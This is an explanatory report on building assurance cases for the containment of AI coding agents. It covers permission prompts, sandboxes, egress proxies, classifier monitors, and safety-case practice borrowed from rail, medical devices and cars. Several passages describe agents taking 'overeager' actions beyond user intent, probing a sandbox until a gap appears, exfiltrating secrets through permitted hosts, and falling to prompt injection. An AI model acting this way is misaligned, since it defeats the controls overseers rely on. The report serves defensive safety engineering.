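# Assurance cases for the containment of AI agents

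## Agents, harnesses and assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and car makers, hospitals and builders of high-rise housing have since taken them up. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

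One property that such a case could support is containment, which means that an AI agent can cause no effect outside a stated permitted set. An agent is an AI model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and continues. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. According to Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, it becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the harness, gives it at least a memory and some tools. The harness also carries out the model's actions and applies the rules on them. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, two of which, the permission model and the sandbox, exist to restrict the agent.

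### One action, from output to effect

Suppose a coding agent is allowed to read and write one repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), run the project's tests, and download packages (ready-made code libraries) through one proxy. A test fails because a library is missing, so the model tries to install it.

The model produces only text. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each time the harness queries the model, the model either writes a final reply or requests a tool call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A request for the shell, the tool that runs typed commands, contains the command and may add a working directory and a time limit. The request changes nothing outside the model unless other software acts on it.

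The harness checks the request against the permission rules, which allow some actions, forbid others and refer the rest to a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness makes this check before the command runs, based on the command's text. The text may not show what the command will do. For example, a command to run the tests executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just written those files.

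If the rules allow the command, the harness runs it inside the sandbox, an isolated environment built from process limits, a container or a virtual machine. In this example, the sandbox lets the command write only to the repository. The operating system enforces that limit on the command's process and every process it starts. As Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation, the limit therefore holds regardless of what the model chose to run.

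The installer now has to reach a package registry on the internet, and the sandbox gives it no direct route. On Linux, Claude Code places each sandboxed command in its own network with no outside connection. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of permitted hosts, then forwards or refuses the connection. Restricting which outside destinations and functions the agent's network traffic may reach is called egress control. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname and does not look inside encrypted traffic. The settings in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* can also restrict the HTTP method, and so whether a request may fetch or send data.

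Effects occur only at this point, when the registry receives a request and new files appear in the repository. The harness then appends the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again, which can happen hundreds of times in a long task.

Products often put only part of this path behind the boundary. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in file tools and the add-on servers that supply further tools run outside it under permission rules. Codex, as Bolin describes it, likewise sandboxes its own shell tool and leaves tools from outside servers to enforce their own limits. A user can close this gap in Claude Code by running the whole agent process inside a container or virtual machine, which Anthropic recommends when file tools need the same restriction. The gap matters a great deal to an argument for containment, because a file tool outside the sandbox can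 reach the disk and an argument about the sandbox does not cover that access. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) makes its guarantee conditional on "effect exclusivity", which means that every outside effect open to the agent passes through the checked interface.

Permissions and the sandbox can also fail separately, so Gertler and colleagues do not merge them into one "security layer". An agent can delete all the work in its repository without leaving a sound sandbox, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox.

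### From approving actions to limiting access

Claude Code began with the simplest defence available, which let it read files freely but required a person to approve every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and says the problem appeared within weeks.

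Even attentive users might approve 93% of requests, since most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless. A better measure of carelessness would be the share of harmful requests that users approved. Still, the prompts interrupted users often and rarely changed what happened. Experienced users seem to have noticed this. They auto-approved about twice as often as new users, and more often stopped the agent mid-task instead.

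Replacing the tired human reviewer with a second model helps, but the model also makes mistakes. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier judges the commands. According to Anthropic, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted. If the misses were independent, there would be a 61% chance of missing at least one of five such actions. Any reviewer that judges actions one at a time has some error rate, so the chance of a miss grows with the number of actions an agent takes.

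Limiting an agent's access avoids having to judge whether each action is safe. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the attempt comes from a careless user, an attacker or the model looking for a shortcut. Anthropic therefore added a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that confines writes to the workspace and closes the network by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with an open network could send out any secret file it can read, and one with an open file system could tamper with files to gain network access.

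Other developers have taken a similar approach. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex inside a sandbox and asks for approval mainly when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar choice at Microsoft for the Azure SRE Agent. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials made it more autonomous but less safe, so the team moved control out of the model and into the runtime around it.

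A sandbox needs upkeep because every new capability has to be configured, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges. If the sandbox blocks legitimate work, people are tempted to loosen it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code lets the model ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, a person, the classifier or an existing rule can approve the retry. An administrator can disable these retries. Otherwise, the sandbox is only as reliable as the approvals it was meant to replace.

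### Claim, argument and evidence

A developer can use an assurance case to show that such a boundary works. The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence, in a given context. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. For the coding agent, one claim might be that no command it runs can change a file outside the repository. The evidence might be the sandbox's configuration file and a log of tests in which commands tried to write elsewhere and failed. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim: every command starts inside the sandbox, child processes inherit its limits, the tests tried the relevant ways of writing a file, and the tested configuration is the one in daily use. Engineers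 often draw this reasoning as a diagram.

In the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, "sound" means that the conclusion follows necessarily from the premises and that all the premises are true. ISO/IEC/IEEE still expect some doubt to remain, including doubt about the step from supporting claims to conclusion, the scope of the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. A case should assert its claim only with as much confidence as its argument and evidence justify.

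A checklist has no place to record that kind of doubt. It records that someone completed each prescribed item, but not why the items together should produce the property. "Sandbox enabled: yes" can be true of an agent whose file tools run outside the sandbox. A test report might record that the sandbox blocked five hundred attempted writes, but it doesn't explain why the sandbox should also block the next attempt, made by a method nobody tried. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that it did not crash in testing is one part of the argument. Checklists and test reports can both serve as evidence in an assurance case, but neither can replace the argument.

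The stated setting is as much a part of an assurance case as the claim, since a car that is safe on a road may be unsafe on rough ground. For an agent, the setting includes the model, the harness and all their configuration options, and small differences can matter. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example, the tool by default runs commands without one, but a single option makes it exit instead. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agent harnesses, tested 14 pairings of model and harness and found failures in every one. The ranking of models by safety also changed markedly from one harness to another. A claim that a given model "is contained" therefore has no definite meaning unless it names the configuration. The case also needs maintenance, because a change to the system, its surroundings or its use can make a premise false.

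### Containment and its neighbours

Containment is one of several claims a developer can make to argue that an agent will do no serious harm, and evidence for one claim often does little to support the others.

The developer might claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case of this type. The evidence comes from capability tests, which measure the model together with whatever harness the testers used. Gertler and colleagues note that GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks on CORE-Bench, a test of agents, in one harness and 6.7% in another. An agent that fails a task may therefore succeed with a better harness or with the next model. A containment claim concerns only what the agent can reach, so the developer can assume that the agent has every skill.

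A claim about disposition holds that the model will behave well even where it could do damage. Training, instructions and classifiers all support such a claim. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. These rates describe how the model tends to behave under the attacks tested.

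Containment is meant to work regardless of what the model does. Moon and Varshney formalize this by treating the AI as a procedure with no content, which may return any action that the interface can express. If the harness keeps to its policy for every such action, the argument does not depend on the model's training or intentions. They compare this with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity when active control is lost.

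A broad containment claim can still rest on limited evidence. Moon and Varshney class ordinary sandboxes as having only empirical support, because engineers audit and test them but do not formally verify the operating system underneath. Some systems that look contained may also owe part of that result to the model. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 328 cases run on seven widely used harnesses, found that containment varied substantially when only the model changed. A boundary that held for every action would give the same result with any model, so either the better-behaved models refrained from unsafe actions, or the boundary had holes that only some models found.

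An assurance case may also claim that someone would notice misbehaviour. OpenAI keeps logs of Codex's prompts, approvals, tool results and proxy decisions, and uses an AI system to sort through the alerts for its security team. This can catch misbehaviour that a boundary permits, but often only after it has happened, which is too late if the agent has deleted a database or leaked a key. Containment can also make detection harder. When Anthropic put its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine, customers found that their own monitoring software could no longer monitor activity inside it.

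Containment leaves many risks uncovered. For example, the coding agent is allowed to write to its repository, so containment permits it to plant a subtle fault there, even if someone later ships the code to customers. To cover this risk, an assurance case needs a claim about the model's behaviour or about the people who review its work.

Assurance cases have three known weaknesses relevant to these claims. Confirmation bias leads authors who want a system approved to collect supporting evidence and pass over contrary evidence, which can produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Unstated assumptions make the argument depend on something nobody has checked, such as that a permitted host can only supply packages. Irrelevant evidence makes a case look stronger than it is, as would happen if a developer cited the 84% fall in prompts as proof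 that the sandbox holds.

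## What rail, medical device and car safety ask of an assurance case

A company that sells a harness rarely controls how its customers set it up. The customer picks the model, the permitted hosts and the extra tools, and decides whether a command that fails in the sandbox may be rerun outside it. Makers of railway signals, infusion pumps and car electronics have the same problem, because a part that is safe in one installation can be dangerous in another. Their industries have shaped their rules for assurance cases around this problem, though mostly for parts that break by accident.

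### Railways

EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic railway signalling. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) is the British version of the current edition, which the European standards body CENELEC approved in April 2026. The draft text of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. This is narrower than the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of an assurance case, because a product can meet all its specified requirements and still be unsafe if the specification omits a necessary one.

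*The Formal Representation of the Safety Case Processes* (Müller, Drewes and colleagues, 2017) lists six parts that the standard requires. The system definition sets out exactly what the case covers. A quality management report and a safety management report describe how the maker kept errors out of the design and dealt with hazards. The technical safety report explains why the design is safe, including when components fail. The case then lists the other safety cases it relies on and ends with a conclusion. For a coding agent, that list would need to cover the operating system, the container software and the package proxy, but these rarely have safety cases of their own.

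The standard also distinguishes three levels of safety case. *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains them. Each level has a rough counterpart for a coding agent.

| Level | On the railway | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A reusable product meets a safety target in many possible systems | The sandbox confines writes to whatever folder the customer names |
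| Generic application | A set of products meets the target for one type of use | Harness, sandbox and proxy together contain an agent that works on one repository |
| Specific application | The connected system works safely in one particular installation | This company's agent, with its own list of hosts, is contained on its own machines |

The specific case has two halves, one for the design and one for the physical installation. For an agent, the design is the configuration the security team wrote, and the installation is whatever is running on each developer's laptop, which can easily differ from that configuration.

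A supplier's assurance case is never enough on its own. Ireland's national rail regulator, CRR, accepts only an application-specific safety case as support for putting a system into service, according to its 2021 *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*. Applicants may refer to generic cases to avoid repeating work. By the same logic, a harness supplier can show that its sandbox enforces the rules a customer gives it, but only the customer can show that a particular agent is contained.

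The levels connect through safety-related application conditions, which the user of a product must meet for the product's safety case to hold. For example, a sandbox supplier might require customers to turn off retries outside the sandbox. The company that builds the larger system takes over these conditions from all its suppliers. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' non-binding *Clarification Note on Safe Integration* (2020), the company must show that it controls every risk it takes on this way, either by meeting the supplier's condition or by making the risk acceptable in some other way. It may not pass a requirement to anyone who cannot fulfil it. A harness supplier therefore could not deal with a risk by telling its customers to make sure the model never tries to leave the sandbox.

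Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, warn that a large number of application conditions becomes difficult to manage, and that strict ones can obstruct the use of the product. If a condition is ambiguous, the user may never take the measure the supplier intended. For example, a customer could reasonably read "Allow only trusted hosts" as permission to allow a well-known code-sharing site, to which an agent could upload anything it can read.

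Removing an application condition is often better than wording it well. The European Union Agency for Railways recommends involving future operators early, so that engineers can fix risks in the design instead of imposing restrictions on users later. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start, so an assurance case would need a condition telling customers to change that setting. If the tool stopped by default, the case would not depend on customers remembering to change it.

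The agency states that operators must do more than collect their suppliers' conditions and comply with them, because some hazards exist only at the level of the whole system. Suppose the coding agent's harness, proxy and repository host all work as intended, but a separate build server takes whatever the agent commits and runs it with the company's production passwords. The agent's code then has access that the sandbox was meant to deny, and none of the three suppliers had reason to write a condition about the build server. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) makes the same point about train control, where joining the assurance cases for on-board and trackside equipment does not guarantee that the combined system is safe.

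An incident in Wales shows how a case can fail between levels. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line while the signalling system was sending them no temporary speed restrictions. The line had used this type of signalling since 2011. According to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the restriction was 30 km/h, though no accident followed. The false premise was that the signallers' screen always showed the restrictions held by the computer that sends them to trains. Both relied on a single software process, and when it failed, the screen kept showing restrictions that the computer no longer held.

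The subsystem had no generic product safety case. Its supplier's safety report relied on a French version of the product whose design was unfinished and later changed. An independent assessor noticed that there was no full assessment and raised an observation in the most serious category, then closed it after receiving a French review of the earlier design. The screen and the stored data were required to agree, but the test recorded against that requirement could not have shown that they did. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw.

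The supplier told RAIB it could not have written a safety case because the subsystem ran on commercially available hardware and software. Most harness suppliers could say the same about the operating systems they build on. The current EN 50129 has requirements for using such pre-existing items, so a supplier that uses them still needs a safety case, though what the case must argue changes.

### Infusion pumps

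An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, some of them deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The FDA traced many of the problems to software errors, confusing controls, and mechanical or electrical faults in the pumps' design. One pump's software read a single keypress as several.

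Manufacturers usually bring a new pump to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older pump has a design flaw, a comparison may not reveal it. The FDA therefore proposed in 2010 that makers also organise their evidence as an assurance case, and confirmed this recommendation in non-binding guidance in 2014. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) count this guidance among the main examples of a regulator requesting such cases.

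The top claim of a pump's case is that the pump is adequately safe for its intended use in its intended environment. The maker breaks this down by hazard, such as giving too much of a drug, and then by cause. One cause is a single keypress that registers twice, which could turn a rate of 5 millilitres an hour into 55. The maker might claim that the software ignores a second signal from the same key within a fixed interval. Measurements of real keypads, including worn ones, could show that false signals always arrive within that interval, and tests of the software could show that it discards them. The maker might also claim that nurses notice a wrong rate on the confirmation screen, and would have to support this by watching nurses use the pump.

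Laying out the argument this way makes the weak step easier to find. If the maker tested only new keypads, the claim about pumps in a hospital lacks support even if the software tests are perfect. A systems engineer at a US certifying agency told Cheng and colleagues that assurance cases let reviewers be "more focused on what the problem is" when they find one.

Hospitals also configure many pumps themselves by loading a drug library, which lists permitted doses and rates. The pump warns about or refuses settings outside those limits. Its maker can show that the pump enforces the limits, but this doesn't show that the hospital chose the right ones. Similarly, a harness supplier can test that the proxy blocks unlisted hosts but cannot know whether the listed hosts are safe for a particular customer.

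The comparison also puts some responsibility back on the supplier. Pump makers must treat users' foreseeable mistakes as hazards, and misconfiguration is one of them. A harness supplier could watch a sample of customers set up the coding agent from the ordinary documentation, then check what the agent can reach in each installation. If a third of the customers left a file tool outside the boundary, the supplier would struggle to argue that the documentation was an adequate control.

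### Cars and automated driving

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its safety case is an argument that a system has achieved functional safety, which means that malfunctions pose no unreasonable risk. Engineers support this argument with the hazard analyses, requirements, designs and test results they produce during development. The developer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. More dangerous hazards require stricter development methods and more independent review.

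A supplier of chips or software may sell to dozens of carmakers without knowing any of their designs in advance. ISO 26262 lets the supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component built for an assumed vehicle. The supplier writes down what it assumes the vehicle will require of the component and provide to it. A chip maker might assume, for instance, that a separate circuit will reset the chip if it stops responding. The carmaker later checks each assumption against the actual car. If one is false, the carmaker has to change the car, have the component changed or show that the difference does no harm.

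A general-purpose harness fits this description well. Its supplier might assume that the host's operating system has current security updates, that no other program on the machine executes files from the repository, and that the customer keeps passwords out of the folders the agent can read. The supplier could record these assumptions in a register for each customer to check. Carmakers employ safety engineers to do that checking and make formal agreements with suppliers about who does what. But a small software company may install a coding agent in ten minutes with no such process, and the supplier may never learn that an assumption was false. The harness can test some assumptions when it starts, such as whether the sandbox is running. The supplier should probably expect that some customers will not check the rest.

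ISO 26262 also focuses on malfunctions, so it misses hazards that arise without any fault. A proxy that allows a host on its list is working correctly, even if the agent uses that host to send out secrets. Carmakers had a similar problem with automatic braking and lane keeping, where a sensor can work to specification and still misread a scene. They now use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for these hazards. A containment case would have to cover them from the beginning.

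UL 4600, first published in 2020, extends the safety case to self-driving vehicles. The developer must build a safety case for the whole vehicle and everything that supports it, including maintenance, software updates and the data used to train machine-learning components. The standard doesn't set minimum performance or prescribe a design. It contains long lists of hazards, arguments and common mistakes that the case must address, and a developer can leave out a required item only under strict conditions. Independent assessors then examine the case. After release, the developer tracks safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold.

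The lists partly remedy unstated assumptions by giving a developer questions that others have learned to ask. A similar list for harnesses could include tools that run outside the sandbox, retries after a failure and permitted hosts that accept uploads. UL 4600 also rules out relying on a human driver as a fallback. Likewise, a supplier who claims that an agent is contained while working unattended should not rely on a person to reject a bad command.

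Automated driving is harder than containment in one respect, because a self-driving car is safe only if its learned components usually perceive and decide well. The developer therefore needs evidence about those components. A containment case can allow for any choice the contained model makes. It needs evidence that a model makes good decisions only if that model helps enforce the boundary, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does when it approves a retry outside the sandbox.

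### When the contained thing can search

Much of the reasoning in these industries concerns accidental faults. Suppose an accident requires two components to fail in the same hour, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in that hour. If the failures are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely, engineers can multiply the two probabilities to get a one in 100 million chance that both components fail.

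An agent blocked by one barrier can learn from the failure and direct its next attempt at another. Even an agent that doesn't learn can get through by repetition. If one command in 10,000 happens to hit a gap in the sandbox, an agent that runs 1,000 tasks of 100 commands each will hit it ten times on average, and the chance that it never does is around 0.005%. An agent that reads error messages and tries alternatives may need far fewer commands. It may do this without intending any harm, for example while looking for another way to install a missing package.

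The railway standard EN 50129 distinguishes random faults from systematic ones, such as software errors, which are present in every copy of a product and call for careful development methods instead of failure rates. A gap in a sandbox is also systematic, but an agent can test it much more often than normal railway operation tests a fault in a signalling system. The loss of data on the Cambrian line involved an automatic restart of the signalling computer, which happened ten to twelve times a year. A coding agent can attempt a blocked action that many times in a few minutes.

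Rail standards have dealt with deliberate attack mainly by referring to other standards. *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling* (2020) notes that EN 50126, the general standard on railway reliability and safety, does not consider attackers or malware. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) notes that the safety case in IEC 62425, the international counterpart of EN 50129, includes a subsection on unauthorised access. The 2026 edition of EN 50129 has updated guidance on cybersecurity, but BSI still leaves the security requirements to other standards.

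Security engineers have adapted the safety case into the security assurance case. It has the same structure of claims, argument and evidence, but its claims concern what an attacker could do to something of value. Its author therefore has to state what the attacker knows and can already access. Its evidence can also become outdated when the product has not changed. The discovery of a new attack can make last month's penetration test worthless, while a brake test remains informative as long as the brake stays the same.

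ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, requires an assurance case of this type. Engineers list the assets worth protecting and the ways an attacker could damage them, trace possible attack paths, and rate the impact and feasibility of each. They then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk, and keep watching for new vulnerabilities after the car is on sale. The standard also allows a supplier to develop a component out of context, using assumed security requirements, so the method for dividing work between supplier and customer applies to attacks as well as faults.

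The feasibility ratings transfer less well. One common method rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, and by how long the attacker has access. A car thief may have a few minutes beside a parked car, whereas a coding agent starts inside the system with a working shell and can keep trying for as long as the task lasts. Current models also have considerable technical skill, and the agent may know the harness's source code if it is public. An attack path that a supplier rated as infeasible because it needs a patient expert may therefore be feasible for the agent.

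The conclusion argued under ISO/SAE 21434 is also weaker than containment. A carmaker can accept the risk of an unlikely attack and still argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. A containment claim that covers every action the model could emit is false if even one of those actions breaks containment, however unlikely it is. The supplier would have to block that action or make a weaker claim.

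### Whether safety cases reduce harm

Britain has required safety cases in some industries for decades, but nobody has shown convincingly that they prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. The main review they discuss, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, drew on interviews with practitioners and on existing literature, which contained very little systematic measurement. The three regard published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They all work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so their criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

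They also doubt that "do safety cases work?" is the right question. Writing a case takes money and attention that engineers could spend on testing or on following a detailed set of rules, so it is more useful to ask whether a safety case works better than those alternatives. Hardly any safety method has passed such a test. A harness supplier would also need a modular case that customers can build on, and Habli and colleagues say that the wider adoption of modular cases remains an open question.

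In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned about confirmation bias and made the stronger claim that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson replied in a review of the paper that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. Wilkinson has an interest in defending safety cases, since he worked on the British offshore regime and designed much of the Australian one.

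Wilkinson's data cannot settle the argument either. The British series he cites begins in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so it has no earlier figures to compare against. Major disasters are too rare to show a clear trend, and he points out that ordinary injury statistics do not track them. Leveson's comparison would have a problem even with a good source. If governments impose safety cases on industries that are already dangerous, those industries will have high accident rates whether or not the cases help. Britain, for example, introduced offshore safety cases in response to the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

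The more persuasive evidence is about what happens while people write a case. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned the cost.

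Cheng and colleagues heard something similar in their interviews. One analyst described writing down an argument, noticing an assumption in it and asking whether there was evidence for it. Participants also complained that large cases were hard to navigate. They lacked an effective way to update a case when a software change required it, partly because work on the case was not fully integrated into software development and partly because the tools were poor. That would be a serious problem for harnesses that change every few weeks. The researchers invited 45 people, many of them through personal contacts and software safety events, and nine agreed to take part, so the sample probably leans towards people who already valued the method.

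Wilkinson says the British and Australian regimes rely on a competent regulator to challenge each assurance case, and he considers this the main protection against authors who see only the evidence in their favour. A harness supplier that writes and approves its own case would lack that protection.

Habli and colleagues explain that controlled studies of assurance cases are rare partly because no manager wants to pay for the same safety work twice. With agents, such a study would be much cheaper. A researcher could plant known gaps in copies of one sandbox configuration, then ask some teams to write an assurance case and others to spend the same hours on a checklist or direct testing. The researcher would then count the gaps each group found.

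## How the notations set out an argument

Early safety cases were prose reports. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) complained that many of them presented hundreds of pages of fault analysis but did little to explain how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a type of diagram that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, with Tim Kelly doing much of the work. The main alternative is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. GSN is more common. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) found that, of 51 studies of security assurance cases, 27 suggested GSN, nine suggested CAE and six suggested plain text. Both notations draw on a general scheme for everyday arguments that the philosopher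 Stephen Toulmin proposed in the 1950s.

### Toulmin's scheme

Toulmin thought that classical logic neglected most real reasoning, in which the premises make a conclusion likely but not certain. In one of his examples, a man is Swedish, hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholic, and so the man is almost certainly not Roman Catholic. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) lists the six parts of Toulmin's scheme, which apply to the coding agent's package proxy as follows.

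The claim is the conclusion that the arguer wants others to accept, here that the proxy forwards only requests to listed hosts. The grounds are the facts that support it, here the results of a test and a check of the proxy's configuration. The warrant is the general rule that leads from the grounds to the claim, such as "a proxy that has the right settings and passes this test will refuse unlisted hosts in use". Backing is a reason to trust the warrant, such as a review of the proxy's source code. A qualifier, such as "presumably", indicates how strong the claim is. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the reasoning fails, such as the proxy restarting with different settings.

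Toulmin's diagrams showed single steps of an argument. Later writers chained these steps, so that the claim of one serves as grounds for the next, and assurance cases depend on this chaining. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra explain in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* how Toulmin's scheme maps onto both notations. The table combines their account with Rushby's and with the GSN standard.

| Toulmin | GSN | CAE |
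|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim |
| Grounds | Solution or supporting goal | Evidence or sub-claim |
| Warrant | Strategy | Argument |
| Backing | Justification | Part of the argument |
| Qualifier | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Rebuttal | Assumption that the exception does not occur | Side-claim that the exception does not occur |

Without the qualifier, a step based on a mathematical proof can look the same in a diagram as one based on a hunch. Rushby recommends that authors label each reasoning step as certain or merely suggestive, unless every step is certain. The change to rebuttals is less obvious but also has a drawback. A reader who sees "unless the proxy restarts with different settings" may ask when that might happen, but can easily read past "the settings do not change". Newer versions of both methods partly restore the rebuttal by letting authors record defeaters, which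 are reasons to doubt some part of the case.

### Goal Structuring Notation

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, maintains the definition of GSN. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has six core elements:

- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states one claim in a full sentence.
- A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning between a goal and the goals that support it. It adds no claim of its own, and authors may leave it out.
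- A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence, such as a test log.
- A context element defines a term or limits the scope of a claim, for instance by naming the file that holds the list of hosts.
- An assumption, drawn as an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A justification, drawn as an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for choosing a goal or strategy.

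Arrows with solid heads lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, since a goal would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has not yet argued for it, and keeps the gap visible in a draft.

A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, but an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath that element, and the author doesn't have to repeat it. A reviewer who reads only the page on the proxy could therefore miss an assumption about the operating system that the author attached to the top claim.

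Context elements are known to confuse people. Rushby discusses an analysis by Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher, who found that people interpret them in three ways. Suppose the coding agent's top claim has a context element that reads "Configuration C: see settings file". A reader could take this as a definition of "configuration C", as further information about the system, or as an assertion that the running agent has those settings. If the author meant it only as a definition but a reviewer takes it as an assertion, the reviewer will believe that the case covers the agent on each developer's laptop, even though nobody has checked those laptops. Graydon recommends using context elements only for definitions. Rushby agrees, and would then remove them from the diagram and link each term to its definition.

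Large cases need to be divided into modules. An "away goal" repeats a claim supported in another module, so a customer's case could cite the supplier's claim that the sandbox confines writes to a named folder. A contract module can record how one module's argument supports a goal in another. According to SCSC, an author who cites an away goal also asserts that its context and assumptions are consistent with those of the citing argument. The customer therefore takes on the supplier's assumptions, much as with application conditions on the railways. Rushby doubts that GSN settles all the details this needs, and notes that no tool checks whether the claim means the same thing in both modules.

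### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

CAE has only three basic elements: the claims, arguments and evidence found in any assurance case. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lets authors put definitions and scope in the text of the claim. Arrows usually run upwards from the support to the claim. Adelard allows authors to omit the argument element when the approach is straightforward, but considers it good practice to include one. According to Rushby, CAE differs from GSN mainly in putting more emphasis on the written justification for each step and less on the overall structure.

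CAE also offers standard types of step, called blocks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend building cases from just five. For the coding agent, they might work as follows:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim about files and another about the network.
- Substitution carries a claim over from one thing to an equivalent one, such as from a test machine to the machine in daily use.
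- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, so that "the network is closed" might become "no traffic leaves except through the proxy".
- Calculation derives a claim from others by arithmetic or formal proof.
- Evidence incorporation links a claim to evidence that supports it directly.

Each block comes with a side-claim, which states what else must be true for the step to work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team arguing that its test process is sound. The team claims that its way of judging results is sound, that its procedure is sound and that it tested the actual software. These three claims are enough only if nothing else could spoil the tests. That condition is the side-claim, and the team needs evidence for it.

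Side-claims matter most when an author breaks a system into components. Rushby points out that showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe. Similarly, showing that the coding agent and the build server that runs its commits are each safe doesn't show that they are safe together. A GSN author could state the condition that a side-claim expresses, but would have to remember to do so. GSN's rules also don't let an author attach evidence to an assumption, so the author would have to write the condition as a goal to support it with evidence.

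### The proxy claim in both notations

Here is a small part of the coding agent's case in GSN, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Goal G1: The package proxy forwards only requests to listed hosts.
  - Context C1: The listed hosts are those in version 12 of the approved-hosts file.
  - Assumption A1: The proxy's settings do not change after the configuration check.
  - Strategy S1: Argue from the proxy's settings and its behaviour under test.
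    - Goal G2: The proxy's settings allow the listed hosts and refuse all others.
      - Solution Sn1: Configuration check report
    - Goal G3: The proxy refused every request to an unlisted host in the test.
      - Solution Sn2: Refusal test log

The same argument in CAE, with side-claims, would be:

- Claim 1: The package proxy forwards only requests to listed hosts, meaning those in version 12 of the approved-hosts file.
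  - Argument: The settings contain the rule, and the test shows the proxy applying it.
    - Side-claim A: A proxy that has these settings and refused the test requests will refuse every other request to an unlisted host.
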